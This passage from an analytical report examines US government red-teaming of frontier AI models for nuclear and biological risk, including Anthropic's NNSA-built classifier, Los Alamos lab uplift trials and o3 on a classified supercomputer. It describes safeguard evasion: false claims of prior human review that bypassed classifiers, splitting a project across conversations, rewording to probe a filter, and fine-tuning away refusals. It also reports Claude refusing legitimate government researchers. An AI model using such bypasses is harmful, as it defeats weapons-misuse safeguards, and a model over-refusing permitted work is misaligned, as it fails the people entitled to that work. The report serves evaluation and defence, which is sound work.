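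Some of the government's evidence in Washington showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, which Steptoe does not identify. A red-teamer posing as a weapons builder would see such a refusal as a sign that the safeguards work, but a government scientist with a legitimate task would see it as a defect. The judges accepted the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. If NNSA testing leads Anthropic to make Claude more cautious about nuclear subjects, other parts of the government could trust it less.

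Anthropic has a separate version for official users, ClaudeGov, which would reduce the conflict. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov once an agency had deployed it. The court still considered it a risk that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it.

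### Whether the NNSA is still testing Claude

Public documents do not show whether the tests continued after February 2026. In early March an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Red-teaming does not fit neatly into those categories, because testers examine Claude without relying on it for other work. Officials could have argued that Trump's order did not cover the tests, or they could have suspended them as a precaution.

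The Opus 4.6 card can't show whether the NNSA stopped testing after the order, because Anthropic published it about three weeks earlier. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, mentions evaluations for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear ones. This omission is consistent with the NNSA having stopped, but also with Anthropic having merely left its partners' work out of its own summary.

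By the autumn, the law was probably not the main obstacle to continuing the tests. The California judge's permanent injunction covers the designation under the first statute and related agency actions, according to Mondaq, and the order that survived in Washington applies to Defense Department contracts rather than the NNSA's. The waivers in NSPM-11 offered another way to continue. But the injunction does not appear to require the NNSA to work with Anthropic, and it is unclear how far it applies to the Department of Energy's own review.

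The contractors that run the national laboratories had another reason for caution. In February Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and a laboratory contractor or one of its parent companies may well do such business. Mondaq describes a much narrower duty, under which contractors must remove Claude only if a Defense Department contracting officer tells them to in writing. For several months, though, a contractor's lawyers could reasonably have advised against using Claude.

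Whatever the NNSA decided, the episode shows that an unrelated dispute can easily threaten a voluntary testing arrangement. Anthropic's dispute was with a different department over other uses of its model, but the president's response applied to every agency. No one publicly accused Anthropic of hiding a nuclear risk or the NNSA of testing badly. A developer could also disrupt testing, since it can stop supplying models at any time.

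An interruption to the testing would matter because Trump's order restricted only the government's use of Claude. The public could still use it, and Anthropic continued to release new models. Anthropic (2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a September 2026 release on its Transparency Hub. If the NNSA did stop testing, people seeking help with a weapon could still try each new version, but the specialists best able to recognise dangerous help were no longer examining it.

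## The nuclear-conversation classifier built from those tests

On 21 August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier meant to spot people seeking Claude's help with nuclear weapons. The company had built it with the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. It sorts conversations much like a spam filter sorts email, and it let Anthropic apply some of the NNSA's secret expertise to the public version of Claude.

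Anthropic wanted the classifier to catch people building weapons without hindering "legitimate nuclear engineering coursework". A simple search for nuclear words would not do this, because reactor engineers, cancer doctors and weapons builders share much of their vocabulary. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) mixed up the two kinds of conversation. It gave conversations about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the classifier would catch, although the classifier should let talk about nuclear energy through.

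### How the NNSA shared what it knew

After a year of red-teaming Claude, the NNSA wrote a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that a conversation is about developing a weapon rather than energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote it "at a classification level such that it could be shared with our team", but doesn't name the level. The list was most likely unclassified but controlled, so that officials could share it with selected people without publishing it. A classified list would be hard to build into a program that runs on ordinary commercial servers.

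Such a list can work because recognising a dangerous question takes less information than answering it. The imaginary weapons scientist, for example, can't tell Anthropic that programmes tend to stall at stage K or that method B gets them past it. But she could write an indicator that covers detailed questions about ten stages, including K, without singling out K or mentioning B. Anthropic could then flag a user who asks about K without its engineers knowing why K matters.

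This vagueness makes the classifier less accurate. If only stage K is worrying, the classifier will also flag people who ask about the other nine stages. A narrower indicator would cause fewer false alarms but reveal more. Anthropic's engineers also can't tell whether an indicator is broad because the danger is broad or because the NNSA is hiding something specific, so they would not know which indicators they could safely narrow.

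The classifier could leak some of this information if it blocked conversations, because a user could reword a question until it was no longer blocked and gradually learn which subjects worry the NNSA. Semafor reported that the classifier can "block" conversations, but Anthropic describes a program that monitors them and flags some. A user who isn't told about a flag learns nothing from it. However, a flag doesn't stop Claude from answering, so Claude's training to refuse or some other safeguard has to do that.

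Silent monitoring can also flag someone who keeps asking how to build a weapon, and that person is worth noticing even if all of Claude's answers are useless. Heidy Khlaaf's criticism in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* does not cover this use, because she questions whether Claude has any secrets to give away.

### The test on synthetic prompts

Anthropic and the NNSA then had to check the classifier without showing each other classified information or users' conversations. They used synthetic prompts, which are questions made up for the test. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate more than 300 prompts, a number reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

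Some of the prompts were written to be concerning and others were harmless. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The "96% accuracy" in the announcement is the last figure, rounded.

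These percentages also allow an estimate of how many prompts of each kind there were. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the overall error rate (3.8%) equals the miss rate (5.2%) multiplied by the share of prompts that were harmful. That share must have been about 73%. If the total was only slightly above 300, the following numbers fit all three percentages:

| Kind of prompt | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
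|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Harmless | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| All | 219 | 97 | 316 |

These numbers may be somewhat off because the published percentages are rounded and the exact total is uncertain. If they are about right, the detection rate has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for whether the prompts were realistic.

The accuracy figure depends heavily on this mix. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on the same test. On live traffic, where almost all conversations are harmless, a program that never flagged anything would be more than 99% accurate but detect no harmful ones. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more useful than overall accuracy. Axios confused the two rates and had to correct its story, which had described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had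 flagged as harmful.

The way Anthropic and the NNSA ran the test may also have inflated the results. Axios reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If Anthropic used some of the same prompts for both, or adjusted the classifier after seeing its mistakes and then retested it on the same prompts, a good score would partly reflect tuning to those prompts. The usual remedy is to save a fresh set of prompts for the final test. It is unclear whether Anthropic did this.

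Another weakness is that only one outside agency checked the labels, and its experts were confirming labels that already existed. People are more likely to agree with a label they have been shown than to choose it independently. Two specialists might well disagree about a historian who asks for unusual technical detail on an early weapons programme. If two groups had labelled the prompts separately, their rate of disagreement would have shown how many such hard cases the test contained.

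### Why most flags could be wrong

The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless conversations, the chance that it makes no mistake on *n* independent harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

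With 85 harmless prompts, the upper bound is 3/85, or about 3.5%. This may be too low, because the rule assumes that the prompts are independent and typical of real use. Prompts generated from a small number of examples probably resemble one another, so 85 of them would provide less evidence than 85 randomly chosen real conversations.

Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, so a false-alarm rate of a few percent, which would be tolerable if harmful conversations were common, would make most flags wrong. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 10 million conversations are concerning. A classifier that detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

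The next table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates. Its last column shows how many harmless prompts a tester would have to run, with none flagged, to claim with 95% confidence that the classifier's rate is no higher than the one listed.

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Harmless prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 350,000 | 0.03% | 85 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 3,000 |
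| 0.001% | 100 | 49% | 300,000 |

The published test is therefore consistent with both an excellent classifier and one that would overwhelm its reviewers with false flags. At the middle rate, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 800 hours to find the 95 real cases.

Developers can reduce this burden with a second check. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this approach for a different set of classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. Developers can accept more false alarms from the first classifier because a flag leads to another check rather than a refusal.

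Suppose a second check keeps 95% of the real cases and clears 99% of the false ones. The 95 real cases become about 90 and the 10,000 false flags become 100, so nearly half of the remaining flags are right. This works only if the second check has information or skill that the first one lacks. If both wrongly flag the same kinds of conversation, the false flags will remain.

### What happened on live traffic

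By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards. It reported that real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic prompts, which had been clear examples of one kind or the other. Anthropic judged that the classifier still performed well, but gave no rates for live traffic to compare with those from the test.

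After events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, correctly identified them as harmless using the context from several flagged conversations together.

The mistake shows how the false-alarm rate can change even if the classifier does not. During a nuclear crisis, many more people ask about enrichment or warheads, so the classifier raises more false flags at the time when the government would most want to know about a real attempt. A rate measured in a quiet month would be a poor guide to the reviewers' workload during a crisis.

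Anthropic described only one success on live traffic in detail. Some of its red-teamers, who did not know that the classifier was running, entered deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing, and the classifier flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because nobody wrote the prompts with the classifier in mind. But red-teamers trying to provoke Claude may be blunter than someone hiding a real plan. Anthropic also did not report how many of the red-teamers' prompts the classifier missed.

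The share of conversations monitored matters as much as the classifier's detection rate. If Anthropic monitored a tenth of all conversations, a classifier that detected 95% of the concerning ones it screened would catch only 9.5% of all concerning conversations. But a user who held 20 separate concerning conversations would have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, assuming that Anthropic picked conversations at random and the classifier's errors were independent. Such a system is therefore better suited to finding persistent users than to stopping a single dangerous exchange.

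### People who try to avoid detection

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published a test in which skilled people tried to get nuclear questions past this classifier. This is a serious gap, because a capable proliferator would probably disguise the purpose of the questions. Anthropic's experience with some of its other classifiers suggests that such a test would have been worthwhile. Government red-teamers could completely bypass those classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company has since fixed this flaw.

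A user could also spread a project over many conversations, each harmless by itself. Hierarchical summarization may help, but as Anthropic describes it, this step reviews conversations that the classifier has already flagged. If no single conversation looks suspicious, it may have nothing to combine.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a nuclear conversation. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian nuclear facilities. According to the Forum's *Research Update* (2026), the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting suitable material, and dangerous nuclear knowledge matters less.

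Someone planning a theft might ask Claude to work out a site's layout from public documents, or to write a convincing message to an employee. Such requests can look much like any other attempt to get into a protected building. The NNSA's indicators concern weapons development, so a classifier based on them could miss these requests even if it detected weapons development perfectly. Other safeguards, such as those against cyberattacks and fraud, might catch some of them.

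### Other developers and the classifier's status in 2026

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hoped its partnership with NNSA would be a "blueprint" for any developer that wanted to build similar safeguards with the agency. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

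How easily a competitor could do the same depends on what Anthropic was free to share. A competitor given the indicator list or the finished classifier could start almost at once, but one given only a description of the method would have to reach its own agreement with the NNSA, obtain a list, generate prompts and find experts to check the labels. The phrase "in partnership with NNSA" suggests that competitors would have to take this slower route.

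There is no public evidence that another developer has adopted the classifier. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's account, but it did not report that any member had followed Anthropic's example. The Forum's web page on its nuclear work, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, lists a news story about the classifier but does not mention adoption either. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no other developer has adopted it, because the Forum publishes material on nuclear threats only after careful expert review, and a developer might prefer not to publicize a filter meant to catch people unawares.

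The Forum has meanwhile chosen to study the security of civilian sites and materials, because experts at its workshops said it was hard to make progress on weapons development without access to highly classified information. It also wants to design tests that use no sensitive or classified information. Such tests would be easier for companies to share than a list that the NNSA controls, but they could not draw on what only weapons specialists know.

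Even if developers widely adopted the classifier, it would not cover open-weight models. Developers can run a classifier on conversations that pass through their own servers, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without one.

The classifier's status in 2026 is unclear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It names seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development, but not nuclear weapons. This could mean that nobody made a serious nuclear attempt, that the safeguards missed one, or that Anthropic kept a case out of a public document. The company selected its most notable and novel cases, so the classifier may have flagged conversations that the report leaves out.

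It is also unclear whether the NNSA has helped maintain the classifier since President Trump's order to stop using Claude. The order did not end all cooperation between Anthropic and the government. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) cites an official who said that by June, US intelligence agencies had worked with the company on a test in which Mythos found weaknesses in highly secure government systems. But that was a cybersecurity project, and the article does not mention the NNSA.

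Anthropic could keep running the existing classifier without the NNSA, but it would have more trouble updating the indicators, because the NNSA based them on its red-teaming of Claude models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models can carry out longer tasks with less guidance, so a user might now hand over a whole piece of work in one request instead of asking a series of revealing questions. If the NNSA has not revised its list since then, the classifier may rely on warning signs that fewer users now give.

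## OpenAI and Los Alamos: biology at the bench and models on a classified supercomputer

OpenAI has worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory on two projects. In 2024 they began studying how well ChatGPT could help people do hands-on biology, partly to estimate how much it might help someone make a biological weapon. No public document describes this study as classified. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on a Los Alamos supercomputer that is on a classified network. Government scientists there want to use the models for their own work rather than test them for danger.

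### The plan of July 2024

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI had already given written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some of them could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and it gave them what Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) called a "mild uplift" in information. But a person can write down a correct procedure and still fail to carry it out. OpenAI (2024) gave the example of mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass. It is easy to know that an experiment needs it but much harder to do it properly with real samples.

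OpenAI and Los Alamos therefore planned to run the new study, announced on 10 July 2024, in a physical laboratory. Participants would use GPT-4o, which could take in images and speech, so a beginner could show it a bench full of equipment and ask what to do next. The researchers would measure how much the model improved participants' accuracy and their chances of finishing a task. Possible tasks included inserting foreign DNA into an organism (transformation), keeping cells alive in a dish, and separating cells in a centrifuge.

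The researchers chose these ordinary, safe procedures as proxies for harmful ones. A proxy task requires similar skills to a dangerous task but uses harmless materials. Unlike the NNSA's nuclear questions, it also needs no secret answer key, because researchers can see whether the bacteria grow on the plate.

The two announcements differ on who would take part. OpenAI said both experts and novices would. Los Alamos mentioned only experts in describing the experiment, although its main worry was that AI could make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat. According to Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab*, the first experiment would involve helping someone with little skill in molecular biology make *E. coli* bacteria produce insulin.

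Nick Generous, a deputy group leader at Los Alamos, said in OpenAI's announcement that the laboratory's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the work. Los Alamos wrote of an AI Risks and Threat Assessments Group (AIRTAG), presumably the same unit, whose broader job was to understand the benefits and risks of AI and promote its secure use. It is unclear how much the group contributed, because the scientists who later published the results listed their affiliations as two biology groups and the laboratory's National Security AI Office.

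Both organisations linked the study to Executive Order 14110, which had given the national laboratories a role in evaluating frontier models. NSM-25, with its classified biological pilot, came later.

### Ten beginners in a real laboratory

A year later, the public still had no figures. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory on 2 July 2025, reported that non-experts had used AI to learn how to engineer *E. coli* to produce and purify insulin. It said the findings showed ways AI could raise novices' skills for good or harmful purposes, but it did not give the number of participants, their success rate or the performance of a comparison group.

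*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), published on 15 December 2025, described a narrower study than the one announced. The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience and did not recruit any experts. Five participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other five could also type questions to ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model.

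The researchers had first tried a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly relied on its written instructions instead. It also invented details of the equipment, often telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The team switched to o1, which seemed to fix the problem, although some users complained that its long answers slowed them down. The original question about voice and vision therefore can't be answered from the published comparison.

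The task took three days. On the first day, participants put a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) into the bacteria and left them to grow overnight. The plasmid carried the gene for proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. On the second day, they grew a colony of the altered bacteria and switched the gene on. On the third day, they collected the cells so that laboratory staff could check for proinsulin with a mass spectrometer. Anyone who failed got a second attempt.

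| Result | Internet only (5 people) | ChatGPT o1 and internet (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 | 3 |

Such small differences could easily be due to chance. Suppose that ChatGPT made no difference and that the same four people would have finished on their first attempt in either group. The chance that at least three of the four ended up in the ChatGPT group is

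[C(5,3) × C(5,1) + C(5,4) × C(5,0)] / C(10,4) = 55/210 ≈ 26%,

where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The same calculation for confirmed proinsulin gives 50%. With five people in each group, the gap has to be at least four people before this chance falls below the customary 5%.

Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance and call the results "consistent with" uplift, a weaker claim than the one Los Alamos had made in July. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for instance by working with them on another prompt. This kept participants moving through the protocol, but it makes the study a poor model of someone working alone and may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

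The researchers published whether each person passed or failed on each day, so readers can spot a mistake in the text. They write that one more internet user succeeded on the second attempt, but the individual results list two, which matches their total of three.

The public record indicates that the study was unclassified, although it took place at a weapons laboratory. Neither the announcements nor the paper describes it as classified. The paper names the plasmid, the model and the laboratory supplies, and a human-subjects board approved the work. Los Alamos paid for it from its own research funds, while OpenAI provided access to the models and technical advice. OpenAI later described the collaboration as assessing the risk of advanced models "in creating bioweapons", although the study's task was making proinsulin. The company could have been referring to separate, secret work, but it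 was more likely describing the purpose of the study.

### A larger trial with published results

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of the same kind. (An LLM is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.) From late June to late August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so these filters could not interfere.

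The tasks imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants made a harmless carrier virus of the kind used in gene therapy. The core tasks were, in order, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Unlike at Los Alamos, nobody helped participants who got stuck. They received goals rather than instructions and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

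Four of the 77 people with a model (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). With nine successes in total, different outcomes for two or three people could have reversed the result, so it does not show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with the models having cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

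The researchers had more data on partial progress. People with a model did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. (*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, gives 16 of 17, perhaps because it counts the steps differently.) In cell culture, 68.8% of people with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without one, and the people with a model tended to succeed about six days sooner.

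Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). So AI most likely gave a modest benefit, but it may not have helped at all. A much larger effect on the average task looks unlikely, at least for beginners using those models.

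The participants' chats suggest that the benefit was modest because the models, though able to explain how to grow cells step by step, often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show the physical technique. As the trial went on, participants with a model became less convinced that it had helped them, while those without one became more convinced that it would have.

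Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. Anthropic alone has since released Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5. The company's uplift trial of Opus 4.6 doesn't update the laboratory result, because the participants only wrote reports. Hong and colleagues' estimate is a useful baseline for a later trial, but it isn't reassuring evidence about the models of late 2026.

### What readers can check

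Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial, so they did not choose the comparison of 5.2% with 6.6% after seeing the results. But the estimate of 1.4 comes from an analysis they designed afterwards and labelled as such. The people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in, so they could not favour one group.

The counts also show how far the conclusions depend on the researchers' choices. The main analysis counts the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Among those who stayed, the difference in cell culture widens to 79.7% against 62.5% and becomes statistically significant. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. The same data could be fairly reassuring to a reader who cares most about finished viruses and worrying to one who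 cares more about how far beginners got.

Readers can't do any of this with the NNSA's tests of Claude. By publishing its pilot in detail, Los Alamos showed that a biological stand-in task can avoid the secrecy that surrounds nuclear questions.

### Choosing a stand-in task

The Los Alamos pilot is probably more useful for what the researchers learned about running such tests than for its results. Romero-Severson and colleagues list five requirements for a good stand-in task, in order of importance. The table compares both studies against these requirements.

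| Requirement | Meaning | Los Alamos pilot | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neither the materials nor a likely mistake creates a hazard | Bacteria producing proinsulin | Harmless carrier virus, with safety training |
| Resolving | People without the model rarely succeed | 3 of 5 succeeded | 5 of 76 succeeded |
| Representative | The task resembles what an attacker would have to do | General genetic engineering | The main steps in building a virus |
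| Segmented | People who fail one part can still try the others | Failure usually ended the attempt | People could work on several tasks in parallel |
| Objective | Success depends little on an observer's opinion | Growth and mass spectrometry | Fixed criteria and blinded judges |

Researchers can learn little from a task even when it is hard enough for the comparison group. In Hong and colleagues' trial, almost everyone failed to finish, with or without a model, but the researchers learned more from the intermediate steps they had also recorded. This supports the advice from Los Alamos to split a task into parts and collect detailed observations rather than rely on a single overall result.

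The Los Alamos team doubts that researchers can easily find a task that is both resolving and representative. They suggest starting with one that fits a specific threat, such as a lone attacker with little money, then making the task harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples. But these obstacles could distort the result, because a model that is good at spotting a mislabelled sample would score well even if real attackers usually fail for some other reason.

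Secret intelligence on past weapons programmes might show which skills held people back, and cleared specialists could use it to choose test tasks without revealing it to participants. Without such intelligence, researchers have to argue from published science that success with a harmless organism predicts success with a dangerous one. Even if the tasks matched well, the test would cover only the laboratory work, not whether someone could obtain a dangerous organism or use it as a weapon.

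As a rule of thumb, Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest at least 100 people in the group with the model to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, assuming a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. That number is low, because if each person independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that none of the 100 succeeds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about 300 people to bring that chance below 5%.

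A developer could not run such a study for every new model, since even a small one can take months to plan and carry out. The team would instead run a few large studies, find the points where a model helps people, and turn those points into automated tests. For example, if beginners depend on a model to tell them how to operate a particular machine, a developer could test every new model on questions about operating it and perhaps have the model refuse the most worrying ones.

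### Reasoning models on Venado

Scientists at Los Alamos were also interested in OpenAI's models as research tools. In September 2024, the day after the company released o1-preview, researchers from the laboratory and the University of Michigan started a quick trial of the model's usefulness to scientists. Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) report in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security* that almost twenty people used it on 16 technical problems, from designing metal alloys to monitoring power grids. Most thought it as capable as a graduate student working as an assistant, and all but one considered access to such models important or essential. Pruet and colleagues did not present the trial as rigorous.

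On 30 January 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply models for this kind of work. It said it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or a related model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, where scientists from Livermore and Sandia would also use it (*Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network. Axios reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the new Trump administration (*OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025).

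In May, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security brought the weights (trained parameters) of o3, a newer model than o1, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. Keating (2026) reports these details in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes at length.

By 28 August 2025, o3 was running on Venado on the classified network. Keating dates the machine's move to August, while Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) says only that it happened earlier in the year. The laboratory's planned uses for Venado included studying how plutonium ages and ensuring "effective guardrails against biological threats". In the NNSA's announcement (NNSA, 2025), Teresa Robbins, then its acting administrator, said the agency was using AI to analyse diagnostic data, design experiments and improve the running of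 facilities.

OpenAI's one assurance about safety was a promise that work on nuclear security would involve "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say how many researchers had clearances or at what level, including whether any had Q clearances. It also did not say who would review proposed uses or what they would reject. Even OpenAI researchers with clearances could read the scientists' conversations with o3 only if they had a need to know.

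The scientists who use the machine presumably also need clearances. Research on plutonium for warheads often involves Restricted Data, so many users probably have a Q clearance. Los Alamos has not announced the network's classification level.

### Why this is use and not testing

Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has described anyone on Venado posing as an attacker, rating how dangerous o3's answers are, or deciding how much help would be too much. Reviewing use cases doesn't replace this testing, because it concerns what scientists may do with the model rather than what a malicious person could get from it.

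*The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”* describes a one-day event on 28 February 2025, when about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories entered more than 20,000 prompts into OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported many promising research questions from the day but no measurements of risk.

The plan to work on biological guardrails is the best reason to suspect that Venado is also used for testing. This work could include red-teaming o3 itself, but it could equally mean using o3 to build better screening tools or to study other models. The announcement gives the plan only a single phrase, and there are no published results, so it is unclear which is meant. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it expected the partnership to lead to broader work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but no programme had been agreed.

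Weapons scientists could also discover a dangerous capability by accident while using o3 for their work. They would notice if it solved a problem that had taken a weapons programme years. But they would probably have given it secret data or used their own knowledge to frame the question, so a good answer would be weak evidence of what o3 could do for someone without either. Testers would have to ask the question again as an outsider would, and record the failures as well as the successes.

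### What Venado shows about moving a model

Testing companies' models in secure facilities requires moving them there, and in NSM-25 Biden had asked for tools to do so quickly. OpenAI's delivery to Venado shows that a leading developer was willing to let the weights of one of its best models leave its own computers, and that a weapons laboratory could run them on a classified machine. Three laboratories could share the installation, so a developer might not have to deliver a separate copy to each.

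Almost seven months (210 days) passed between the agreement and the announcement that o3 was running on the classified network. Some of that time probably went into moving Venado itself onto that network, so a second model should take less time. This kind of delay would not have counted towards the 30-day limit in NSM-25.

Keating describes scientists using the system for a wide range of research before Venado moved to the secure network. If his order of events is right, the laboratory moved a machine with a model already on it, and the hardest step, bringing weights into an existing classified system, may also remain unproven. Regular testing would require that step repeatedly, because a result for o3 may not hold for its successors. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has said how often they can replace the model.

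Testers would also need time on the machine. One of Keating's interviewees said that demand for the new tool was overwhelming and that he was surprised how quickly people had come to depend on it. NNSA (2026) has since announced plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which could meet some of that demand.

Where a model's weights are stored affects what testers can do with them. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) reports that, under its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI provides models only through the cloud, keeps control of its own safeguards and has employees with security clearances involved. It does not supply versions without safety training. These terms limit misuse by the customer, but they would also restrict a tester who wants to know what a model could do if it didn't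 refuse.

With the weights on a government machine, cleared specialists could in principle fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and question it without OpenAI seeing the conversations. OpenAI has not published its terms for Venado, so it is unclear whether it allows this. A laboratory that wanted to use the same arrangement for testing would have to agree with the developer on whether testers could do this before the weights were delivered.

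## Commerce's testing agreements and the NSA's cyber benchmark

The Commerce Department runs no weapons laboratories, so its testing unit, CAISI, borrows specialists from agencies that do. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's measurement and standards agency. CAISI has testing agreements with five developers and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, through which other agencies take part in testing. In June 2026 President Trump gave the leading role in classified cyber testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main agency for electronic spying and cyber operations.

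### The TRAINS Taskforce

The AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024, about four weeks after President Biden signed NSM-25. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the subjects the taskforce would cover, including nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

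The institute chaired the taskforce. The Defense Department took part through the NSA and its own AI office, Homeland Security through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the health department through the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy brought ten national laboratories. Its version of the announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), names all three weapons laboratories and Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. Neither version names the NNSA, although NNSA staff could attend as part of the department. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part, but NIST has not named the newcomers.

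The members were to develop new test methods together and "conduct joint national security risk assessments and red-teaming exercises". Here "joint" may only mean that several agencies work on the same test. For example, the NSA and CISA could examine a model's hacking skills together without involving a biologist or a weapons scientist. A joint multi-domain exercise would need specialists from several fields to examine one model in one scenario.

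None of the public announcements about the taskforce describes an exercise of that kind or names a model that the members have tested together, even in a single field. The members may have held exercises in secret, and the results of a nuclear one would almost certainly be classified. Still, NIST could have disclosed that an exercise took place without revealing what happened in it, as Anthropic did with the NNSA's tests of Claude.

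The two representatives of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in Washington state were a research psychologist who works on AI literacy and the leader of the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). The psychologist expected to help evaluate models before release and find out whether people could use them for harm. Neither job title suggests expertise in weapons, so the representatives would presumably have called on colleagues for that.

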